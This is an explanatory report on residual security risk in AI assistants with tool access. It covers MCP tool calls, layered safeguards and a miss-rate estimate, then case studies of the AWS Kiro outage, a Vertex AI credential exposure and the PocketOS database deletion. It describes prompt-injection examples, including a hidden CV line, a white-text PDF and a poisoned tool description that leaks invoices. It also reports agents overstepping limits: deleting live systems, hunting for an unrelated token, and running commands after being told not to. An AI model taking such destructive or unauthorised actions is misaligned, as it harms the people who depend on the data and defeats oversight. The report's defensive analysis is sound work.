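# Residual security risks of AI assistants with tool access after technical safeguards

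## How assistants use tools, what safeguards do, and what risk remains

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer requests written in ordinary language. Many assistants now also use tools to read mail, change files, query databases and run commands. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, and separate software carries it out. People usually call an assistant an agent when it takes several such steps on its own.

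Companies put safeguards around tool calls. A safeguard is any technical measure that prevents, limits or detects a harmful call. Safeguards lower the risk but don't remove it, and security engineers call what remains residual risk. How much remains depends a good deal on where each safeguard is placed and what information it receives there.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a team keeps a shared folder with four years of drafts and signed contracts, and one member types, "Tidy up the shared folder and get rid of what we no longer need."

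The assistant's program, the client, needs a list of tools to offer the model. Many products get it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to programs that offer tools, called MCP servers. By July 2026, the main MCP software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. When the client asks for the list, the server returns a definition of each tool: a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it expects. Here the list might include `list_files`, `read_file`, `move_file` and `delete_file`. The client gives the model these definitions along with the user's request, but the tools' code stays on the server. If the description of `delete_file` doesn't say whether the tool erases a file permanently or moves it to a recycle bin, the model has no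 way to tell.

The next step is choosing a tool. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them from context without a person picking one. For example, the model may start with `list_files` and, some steps later, produce a call to `delete_file` with a document path that the user never typed. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may assemble the contents of a call that the user never directly inspects.

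The client sends the call to the server, which executes it under some account. This may be the user's own account or one that the company created for the assistant, with much broader permissions. Often the server presents a token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service with the permissions attached to it. If the assistant's account has more permissions than the person instructing it, that person can use the assistant to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

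The result then returns to the model as text, either "deleted" or an error. The specification advises clients to pass execution errors back so that the model can correct itself and try again. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but it also means that the model may respond to "permission denied" by trying to reach the same end another way, such as overwriting a file that the account cannot delete. Each result feeds the next round of planning, and a one-sentence request to tidy a folder could lead to three hundred calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and attributes much of the danger to combinations of calls.

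### The safeguards along the path

Login establishes which person or program is calling. The account's role, a named set of permissions, then determines which operations it may perform on which files. This check does not consider the conversation with the user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six security agencies from five countries, warns against systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because outdated permissions then stay in force.

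The principle of least privilege limits which permissions a role should include. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also applies it to processes that act for users, which should get only the minimum access their tasks require. An assistant asked to tidy up the folder could be given access to that folder only, with permission to move files to an archive but not to delete them. But "tidy up" does not specify the minimum access needed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent can choose between plans that need different permissions, and that its plan is often incomplete when the user grants them. The available permissions can also be broader than a task requires. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to add one calendar event but has to grant access to the entire calendar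 interface, including the power to change existing events. The system presented in the paper allows narrower permissions, down to writing on a single day.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes the software executing the call can reach. It can block access that a check on the call itself may miss, such as when a script opens a network connection that the call doesn't mention. But the assistant can tidy the shared folder only if the folder is inside the sandbox, and the sandbox then doesn't prevent it from deleting a signed contract instead of a draft.

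Input filters screen text before it reaches the model, mainly to catch prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The shared folder might contain a supplier's PDF with white text on a white background, asking the assistant to mail the contracts to an outside address.

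The weakness arises because a language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the user's request and the contents of a file. Programmers could fix SQL injection, an older flaw that let attackers enter database commands through web forms, because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. Filters that look for known phrases work poorly because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. David C calls models "inherently confusable", thinks a complete fix may never come, and puts more faith in safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

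Data loss prevention (DLP) checks content before it is sent out. Its rules match labels such as "confidential" or patterns such as card numbers. In Microsoft's products, they can inspect the parameters of a tool call and block sensitive data. Such a rule could stop the contracts from being emailed out if someone had labelled them, but it would not stop an ordinary deletion, which sends nothing out. DLP is also less reliable when sensitivity depends on context. Doshi and colleagues give a hypothetical example with no attacker, in which a calendar agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and then mentions the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers.

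A permission prompt stops the call and asks a person to approve it. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show its inputs first. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) described a case very similar to the folder example. A user asks for a clean-up of old files, the model picks `delete_file`, and the client lists the files in a dialog before anything happens. If the person at the dialog made the request, they know directly what was wanted, an advantage no other safeguard on the path offers. But they have limited information about the call, because the dialog may show a file's name without its contents.

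People also tend to grant too much access when permission prompts overwhelm them, according to earlier research cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

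MCP lets a server mark its own tools as read-only or destructive, and a client may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only. The marks are only hints, and a tool marked read-only can still delete files, so clients must treat the marks as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An unmarked tool counts as potentially destructive by default, though according to the project, clients vary in how strictly they follow this.

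Automated checks examine a proposed tool call before it runs. Some are fixed rules, such as allowing no deletions outside a given folder or no more than twenty in a row. These rules apply consistently but cover only what their author foresaw. Other checks use a second language model, which can read the conversation and estimate whether the call fits the request. Doshi and colleagues accept that such checks make agents more reliable but don't consider them a guarantee, since a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

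Blocking a tool call can itself cause harm. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification, and a monitor correctly ends the job. This protects the user's data but loses the deposit.

Logs and backups help after an action has taken place. A log records which account made which call and when, but often not why. If an attacker manipulates an agent that acts under its usual identity, the log entries look legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise denying agents write access to the logs. A backup can restore a deleted contract if somebody notices the deletion in time and the assistant's account could not delete the backup too. It cannot recall a contract that has already been sent by mail.

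### Why permission does not settle intent

Even when all of these safeguards work, an assistant might delete the signed contracts from 2023 because their file names look like those of old drafts. In this example, the account had permission to delete files in that folder, no text in the folder misled the model, no data left the company, and the user had clicked "allow" on a list of forty file names. A permission system checks whether the account may delete the files, but not whether the user wants them deleted.

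Bhatia and Neuman distinguish checks against rules from checks against intent by whether anyone can confirm the result. A check against rules has a yes or no answer that can be verified afterwards, such as whether a call stayed inside the permitted folder. A check against intent yields only an estimate, they argue, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it directly. Even the user's own later verdict is unreliable, since people judge a decision by how it turned out. They therefore object to calling any check against intent "verified". This seems too strong for plain cases. A user who has lost signed contracts can say with confidence that this was not the request, and a tester can count such cases. The argument is stronger for ambiguous cases, such as a superseded draft that one colleague still opens every month.

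Sharma and Grossman describe the limits of a permission system they built. An agent asked to find room on a calendar, they write, might delete events to make room. Their system prevents this only if the user has withheld permission to delete. It can ensure that an action is permitted, but not that it is correct, and if the person who writes the permissions leaves out a restriction, the system enforces the incomplete set. They reasonably call access control "necessary but insufficient" for security.

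Better rules would not be enough to close the gap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of a request to delete all `.tmp` files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on the user's project and working habits, which a list of forbidden commands doesn't include. Users also can't name every permission in advance when the agent finds out what it needs as it works.

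A more promising idea is to derive a narrower permission from the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* proposes keeping a record on the server of what the user's request covers. The record can narrow the account's standing permissions but never widen them. For the folder, it could allow moves and deletions there and forbid mail. This would follow Zhou and Zhang's principle that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The hidden sentence in the supplier's PDF could then not cause any mail to be sent. The signed contracts would still be deleted, because the server would also have to infer which files the vague phrase "what we no longer need" covers.

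### Residual risk and a simple estimate

NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". A safeguard can be documented but faulty in practice, so the relevant risk is what remains given how well the safeguards actually work.

That risk has several sources:

- Misconfiguration gives an account more than its task needs or leaves a check switched off, and the person responsible may sit in product, security or IT, depending on how the company divides the work.
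- Unclear tool descriptions lead the model to the wrong tool or the wrong inputs, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that models choose persuasively worded descriptions more often.
- Poor data produces a correct step on a false premise; Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list stale documents among the weaknesses of systems that retrieve text for a model.
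- Human error includes approving a call that one should have refused.
- Safeguards are themselves software, and have faults.

Natanzi and Tang describe risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. For tool calls one can write this as a product:

expected harm per month = calls per month × share that are dangerous × miss rate × harm per miss

The miss rate is the share of dangerous calls that the safeguards let through. Suppose a company's assistants make 10,000 calls a month, ten of which are dangerous. With a miss rate of 10%, one dangerous call gets through each month on average. If a miss costs an average of 5,000 euros, the expected harm is 5,000 euros a month.

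One miss a month is an average. If calls go wrong independently, about 37% of months will have no misses and about 26% will have two or more. A month or even a quarter without a miss is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work.

The measures act on different factors in the formula. Clear tool descriptions reduce the share of calls that are dangerous. Prompts and automated checks reduce the miss rate, while least privilege and backups mostly reduce the harm per miss. Since the factors multiply, halving any one halves the result, and the harm per miss may well be the easiest to halve.

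The inputs differ a lot in quality. The number of calls comes from logs. The share of calls that are dangerous is harder to estimate, because someone has to infer which calls the user would have refused. Measuring miss rates requires tests on calls already known to be dangerous, and such measurements exist for the coding assistant Claude Code. The average harm can be very misleading if most misses do no harm but one in a thousand erases the customer database. The share of dangerous calls also isn't fixed, because an attacker who can retry will do so until a call gets through. The product of these inputs is useful for estimating the order of magnitude of the harm and for comparing two designs, but less useful for setting a budget.

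### When two safeguards fail together

Most companies use several safeguards, and it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. If an automated check misses 10% of dangerous calls and a permission prompt misses 20%, the two together would miss 2%. This holds only if they fail independently, meaning that a miss by the check makes a miss at the prompt neither more nor less likely. The general rule is:

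share missed by both = share missed by the check × share of *those* calls missed at the prompt

Out of 1,000 dangerous calls, the check lets 100 through. If the person at the prompt misses 20% of these, the same rate as for dangerous calls in general, 20 get past both safeguards. But the check passed those 100 because they appeared harmless, and they may appear harmless to a person for the same reason, such as a file name that suggests a draft. In the worst case, the person approves all 100, and the two safeguards together miss 10%, the same as the check alone. The 20% figure would still be accurate for dangerous calls in general, so a company needs to measure the prompt's miss rate on the calls that the check let through.

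Microsoft's security researchers constructed an attack pattern that shows how several safeguards can fail for the same reason. A finance team's agent uses an outside tool that validates suppliers' bank details. A developer of that tool adds a hidden instruction to its description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the request. An analyst then asks a routine question. The tool is on the approved list, the database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the data go to a server that the company allowed when it added the tool. All three checks miss this attack every time, because none of them involves rechecking the description after the original approval. If they failed independently and each missed 10% of dangerous calls, together they would miss one in a thousand. Microsoft recommends adding a data loss prevention (DLP) rule on the outgoing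 parameters and a fresh review whenever a description changes. Either could catch the attack because it uses information that the other checks do not.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend overlapping layers of controls and several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against the system logs. Controls can be more or less independent of each other. Two language models that read the same conversation will probably make many of the same errors, whereas a backup works however the request is interpreted.

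Adding one safeguard can also lead developers to weaken another. Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that if recovery were easy and reliable, developers would be tempted to build weaker checks on intent. If they are right, adding good recovery raises the miss rate of those checks, and an estimate of residual risk that holds the other factors fixed will be too low.

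## Amazon Web Services, December 2025: an outage traced to a misconfigured role

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro is a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. The system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they use and spend. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data on which Cost Explorer ran. According to the newspaper, customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer for 13 hours.

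The outage did little harm, affecting one of AWS's hundreds of services in one of its 39 regions. Amazon attributes the outage to an engineer's excess permissions and denies that AI was the cause. The newspaper's sources attribute it to the agent's decision and to the engineers who let the agent act without intervention.

### What Amazon states and what the newspaper's sources say

In its public reply, Amazon called the outage a brief interruption caused by "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system that customers use. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected".

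The account of the agent's decision and the figure of 13 hours come from four unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon's public reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. longform.social's column *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) opens by saying that AWS has now confirmed the deletion, but none of the AWS remarks it quotes mention it, and the columnist later complains that the company left it out. The deletion is therefore a claim from several insiders that Amazon has had every opportunity to deny and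 hasn't. Amazon has likewise neither confirmed nor denied the 13-hour duration, since its reply describes the length only as "brief".

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Several employees confirmed it, and a senior one spoke of "at least two production outages". Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both answers could be true if something did go wrong with Amazon Q but only in an internal system. AWS also told The Decoder by email that the new safeguards came "following these events", and the plural suggests that there was a second incident. The date is uncertain too. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, placed both outages in December, while other summaries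 of the same newspaper report give "recent months". Because there is no agreed date, affected system or cause, the second incident is weak evidence for any argument about AI agents.

### How the agent came to have the permissions

According to the newspaper's report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. If Kiro sent a command to delete part of Cost Explorer, the access control would therefore have checked it against the engineer's role. The role allowed the deletion, so the command went through.

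Giving an agent its operator's role avoids the confused deputy problem, because the agent can't do anything that its operator couldn't do directly. But the agent gets the whole role, including permissions that the operator doesn't need or doesn't know about. An AWS spokesperson told the longform.social columnist that this engineer had been "confused" about their privileges and had thought they were narrower than they were.

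An excess permission is much more likely to matter once an agent has it, because the agent tries commands that its operator had no plan to use. Suppose a role meant to let an engineer restart a service's servers also, by mistake, lets them delete the whole environment. An engineer who only restarts servers may never discover the mistake, but an agent told to fix a fault may try to delete and rebuild the environment, and succeed.

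The people who manage roles could have prevented this by correcting the engineer's role or by giving Kiro a narrower role of its own for the task. If Kiro had a separate role limited to restarts, the deletion would have failed even though the engineer's permissions were wrong. Excess permissions also contributed when an agent deleted a database at PocketOS in April 2026, but there they were attached to a token rather than to a person's role.

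### Why the prompt and the sign-off did not stop the change

AWS says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that users configure which actions it may take. AWS would not tell the longform.social columnist what authorization Kiro requested in December or how the engineer responded, so it is unclear how the change got past the permission prompt.

The engineer may have changed the default so that Kiro ran without asking, which would fit the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Kiro may instead have asked in terms that hid the deletion. The columnist thinks this more likely and guesses, plausibly, that Kiro asked about cleaning up the environment and making it faster, and the engineer said "sure".

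It is also possible that Kiro described the deletion plainly and the engineer approved it because they believed their role was too narrow for it to do damage. This best fits the spokesperson's explanation that the engineer was mistaken about their privileges, not in approving the request. If so, the prompt and the access control were not independent safeguards, because a single error in the role weakened both. The engineer was less careful at the prompt because they relied on a limit that didn't exist.

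Each explanation would need a different fix. If the engineer had switched the prompts off, AWS could make them mandatory for production systems. If the prompt's wording was vague, Kiro's developers could make it list everything a command will delete. If the engineer misjudged what their role permitted, the prompt could show which permissions the command would use and whether the target is a live system.

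Two people normally have to approve Kiro's proposed changes, Gizmodo reports, but in this case the agent was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. The Decoder also reports that the engineers in both known incidents didn't need the usual second approval. The broader role may have included an exemption from the sign-off, in which case the misconfiguration removed that safeguard too, or the sign-off may have been a custom that no software enforced. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests that engineers could reach production without it in December.

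### Whether any tool could have caused it

Amazon argues that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". An earlier AWS outage supports this. On 24 December 2012, a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process on live data and deleted part of the records that AWS used to manage its load balancers, the systems that spread incoming traffic across servers. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes an outage that lasted almost 24 hours and at its peak affected 6.8% of running load balancers in the region. The developer's access to the data should have required approval each time, but someone had set it to be persistent.

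In February 2017, an engineer following an established procedure mistyped one input to a command and removed far more servers than intended. Amazon's main storage service, S3, took more than four hours to recover fully, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), and the failure spread to services that relied on it. Both accidents did much more damage than the Cost Explorer outage, and neither involved a language model.

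Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. This claim also has some merit. Amazon's leadership had set a goal that 80% of its developers use Kiro each week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If the company came close to that goal, an AI tool would have been in use around many outages by chance alone. Determining whether agents make outages more likely requires the number of outages per thousand changes with and without an agent, and Amazon has given neither number in its replies.

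The critics' best argument, made in a 22 February blog post on longform.social, is that Kiro decided what command to run, whereas an ordinary tool with the same excess permissions would have waited for a person to type one. A person about to delete a live environment would probably hesitate or ask someone. Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolated containers, argues in a blog post that the safeguard for human engineers had always been a colleague asking "are you sure?", and that Kiro had no colleague to ask it.

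The accidents of 2012 and 2017 don't refute this argument, because both were slips. The developer in 2012 didn't realise what they had deleted, and the engineer in 2017 meant to remove only a few servers. By contrast, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion as its plan. Deleting and recreating an environment is a common and sensible repair for a disposable test copy, but an experienced engineer would know not to treat a live service the same way. It is not publicly known whether Kiro had any information indicating that this environment was live.

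But the critics' claim about hesitation is also untested, because nobody has published how often engineers with excessive permissions deliberately delete live systems to fix a fault. The engineer in December might also have hesitated less than usual because of their mistaken belief about their role.

On the available evidence, Amazon is right that a correctly configured role would have stopped the deletion, whoever sent the command. But calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" goes too far if the agent chose the command. The agent seems to have made the deletion considerably more likely than a tool that only carries out typed commands would have.

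The label "user error" is even weaker. Amazon hasn't said who configured the role, and if someone else set it up wrongly, the engineer who used it did not misconfigure anything. After a mistyped command in 2017, the company instead faulted the tool, which had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", and changed it. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. This supports Amazon's view that access was the problem, but it places the fault with the company that granted the access. Amazon has kept to its description. In March, Fortune (2026) still cited "user error" as the company's explanation for the December outage, in an article about separate outages in its retail business.

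### What mandatory peer review changes

With mandatory peer review, engineers and agents using their roles can no longer access production alone. The review brings back the colleague whose absence Docker's post describes, someone who may know that the environment is live or ask why a repair requires deleting it.

AWS made a very similar fix in 2012. After the load balancer outage, it required a separate approval for each access to the production data, and said this rule would have prevented the deletion that caused the outage. AWS said it used this protection "across all of our services" but that someone had failed to switch it on for this data. Thirteen years later, an engineer and an agent reached a production system without a second approval. Because a review rule is a setting that can be left off, a company has to keep checking that it applies everywhere.

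The scope of the new rule is also unclear. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer", or whether "production access" includes access by an agent. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, an agent could make hundreds of changes in that time that the colleague never sees. If the colleague has to approve every change, they may see only the agent's summary, which would leave them no better informed than the engineer was.

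Reviewers also skip checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools. Of those surveyed, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to the project's shared code. The survey covered code, not commands run in production, and SonarSource profits from concern about unchecked code. Still, it suggests that people who distrust an AI tool don't reliably check its output.

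After the 2017 outage, AWS changed its server-removal tool to work more slowly and to refuse to take any part of the system below its minimum capacity, a fix that did not depend on anyone's attention. A comparable limit for Kiro would block the deletion of a live environment even if the engineer and the reviewer approved it. Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" after December but has named only peer review and staff training, so outsiders can't tell whether such a limit is among them.

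### Excess permissions that come from the provider

At AWS, one role had more permissions than the company expected. Security researchers also found excess permissions in the default settings Google's cloud gave customers. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google service on which companies build and run their own agents. The OECD's incident database entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, is dated 31 March 2026.

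When a customer deployed an agent there, the agent ran by default under an account that Google created and managed. The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials from an internal address, where software on Google's machines can look up its own identity. The tool returned the credentials, and the researchers used them outside the agent. They could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, whatever the agent's job was, and download restricted software images belonging to Google.

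The credentials also came with broad authorisation for Google Workspace, including Gmail and Drive, and customers could not edit that authorisation. It did not give access to anyone's mail, because a second safeguard requires a separate permission that Google does not grant by default.

Unit 42 reports testing the method on its own agent and does not report an attack on a customer, although the OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, describes the agents as "exploited". To use the method, an attacker would have to get a malicious agent deployed or take over an existing one. Google has since changed the deployment process and revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses. Google recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, with only the permissions the agent needs.

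That advice makes customers responsible for least privilege, and those who never read the documentation keep the default. Google had also replied that its services were "working as intended" when the security company XM Cyber reported two ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged accounts of this kind in Vertex AI. The number of customers who kept the default account isn't public, so we can't calculate a rate from Unit 42's finding. But a poor default affects every customer who doesn't change it, while the misconfigured role at AWS affected one service.

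### Configuration faults in MCP servers

A count of configuration faults is available for MCP servers. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, collected problem reports, called issues, from the code-sharing site GitHub. They narrowed the collection in several steps:

| Selection step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Repositories using MCP's Python software kit | 13,555 repositories |
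| Without unpopular repositories and those with no recently closed issues | 470 repositories |
| After a manual check that each really offers MCP functions | 279 repositories |
| All closed issues in these repositories | 9,742 issues |
| Issues in English | 8,304 issues |
| Issues that a language model classified as bug reports | 3,591 issues |
| Without stale, duplicate or unreproducible reports | 3,282 issues |
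| Issues related to MCP itself | 407 issues |

For the last step, software grouped the bug reports into 101 clusters by topic. Two researchers read samples from each cluster and judged nine clusters to be about MCP, and a keyword search added more issues. They then read all 407 issues and set aside 24 whose authenticity or cause they could not determine. The remaining 383 received 419 labels because some described more than one fault.

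"Server/tool configuration" was the largest of five categories, with 133 of these labels, or about 32%. The figure is a share of labels, so it would be slightly wrong to say that 133 of the 407 issues were configuration faults. The labels describe bug reports, so the figure doesn't show what proportion of servers are misconfigured.

The category is much broader than access control, and its entries are software faults, not security breaches. Nearly half of its labels, 63, concern calls that fail or run incorrectly, for example because a tool that requires a number receives text. Others concern tools missing from the list offered to the assistant, or responses too long for the model to process. Only 11 concern authorisation, and these include both tools with too few permissions and tools that act outside their permitted scope. The category therefore contains at most 11 labels for faults like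 the one at AWS, under 3% of all 419 labels.

The researchers also surveyed MCP practitioners, and the survey gave a higher figure than the count. About 21% of those who answered the question had encountered an authorisation fault in a tool, and a quarter of those who rated its severity called it critical. The survey had only 41 valid responses, although the researchers had collected more than 10,000 developers' addresses for the invitations.

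Bug reports probably undercount excess permissions by a wide margin, because users report a tool that fails for lack of permissions, while a tool with too many works normally. The engineer's role at AWS presumably also worked normally until December.

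## PocketOS, April 2026: a database deleted with a token that could do too much

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of these customers. Railway, which hosted the database, had recovered the data by 27 April.

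The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had already contacted lawyers and still didn't know whether he would get the data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway some days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which disputes parts of Crane's criticism but confirms how the deletion happened.

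The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April, but some reports give the wrong date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane's post, written that Saturday, places the deletion "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The incorrect reports probably used the date of Crane's post.

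### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. In Crane's account, the deletion then took five steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login or key didn't match what the system expected.
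2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway. A volume is the cloud equivalent of a disk.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume.
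5. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with the backups attached to it.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up during those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

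### What the token was for and what it permitted

A token's scope is what its holder can do with it. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. But the token had account scope, the broadest that Railway offers, so its holder could do anything its owner could, in every project. Any program that could read the file containing the token could use these permissions, unlike those of the engineer's role at AWS.

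Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all and that every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. This is partly wrong. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists three types of token that customers can create in the dashboard, Railway's web interface:

| Token | Where it works |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace, with all its projects |
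| Project token | One environment of one project, such as staging |

All three limit where a token works, but not which operations it permits. A fourth method, OAuth, lets users approve specific permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" and that PocketOS's token had too much access. That would be true if the token had needed to work only in staging, but a token for managing customer-facing domains presumably has to work in production. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other projects, though nothing in the documentation suggests that it would have blocked the deletion of the production volume. Crane's complaint is justified on this point, because he needed a token that could manage only domains.

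Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. In the dashboard, users get an account token by selecting "No workspace", which they could easily mistake for the option with the least access.

### Why the other safeguards failed

The agent had standing instructions from Cursor, known as a system prompt, and project rules that PocketOS had added. Both were text for the same model to read, so they were not independent safeguards, and neither could block a command. Crane counts them as two safeguards that failed at the same moment, though he acknowledges that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

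The separation of staging from production depended on credentials. An agent confined to staging can't change production unless it has a credential that works there, and the account token worked in both. The request also identified the volume only by an ID, a string of letters and digits that didn't show which environment the volume belonged to.

Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop dangerous commands, and a Plan Mode that keeps the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane doesn't mention whether Plan Mode was on, which commands PocketOS allowed the agent to run without asking, or whether a permission prompt appeared, so it is unclear whether Cursor's controls failed or were switched off. A filter that looks for dangerous commands might also have missed this one, because the agent used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, and the word `volumeDelete`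 appeared only inside the request. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

In August 2025, Railway had introduced a safeguard against this kind of mistake, a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, *Changelog #0252*, 2025). The grace period applied to deletions in the dashboard, but the API command that the agent used still deleted volumes immediately.

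One command took away both the data and the backups that customers could restore themselves. Crane writes that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and Railway's *Backups* documentation warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab describes it slightly differently, saying that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. The weakness was already known, and a customer posting as tlonny had asked about it on Railway's forum months earlier, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried about wiping production by accident while clearing test volumes.

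### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had "guessed instead of verifying" that the deletion would affect only staging. Many reports repeated this as an explanation of what happened.

The model's apology is weak evidence of why it ran the command. When someone asks a language model to explain an earlier step, the model generates new text from the conversation so far. By then the conversation presumably included the rules, the command and a question from a user who had just lost a database. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of such a conversation, whatever process inside the model led to the command.

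Some of the agent's output can be checked without trusting the model. For example, a record of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation on volumes, which it never read according to its answer, though no record could show whether it "guessed".

The answer also doesn't fully support Crane's claim that the agent admitted violating every safety rule it was given. The one rule on destructive commands that the agent quotes concerns git, a program for managing versions of code, and gives examples such as overwriting a project's shared history. Deleting a database volume goes against the spirit of that rule, but the wording doesn't cover it. Even without the confession, the command shows that the written rules didn't prevent the deletion.

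### The case against each company

Crane blames both of his suppliers. His case against Cursor is that PocketOS did what vendors recommend, using the most expensive model with explicit safety rules, and still lost its data. He also cites earlier failures. He writes that in December 2025 an agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands, and that a Cursor employee later admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode. These cases are reason to doubt Cursor's controls, but they don't show that the same thing happened in April without knowledge of PocketOS's settings.

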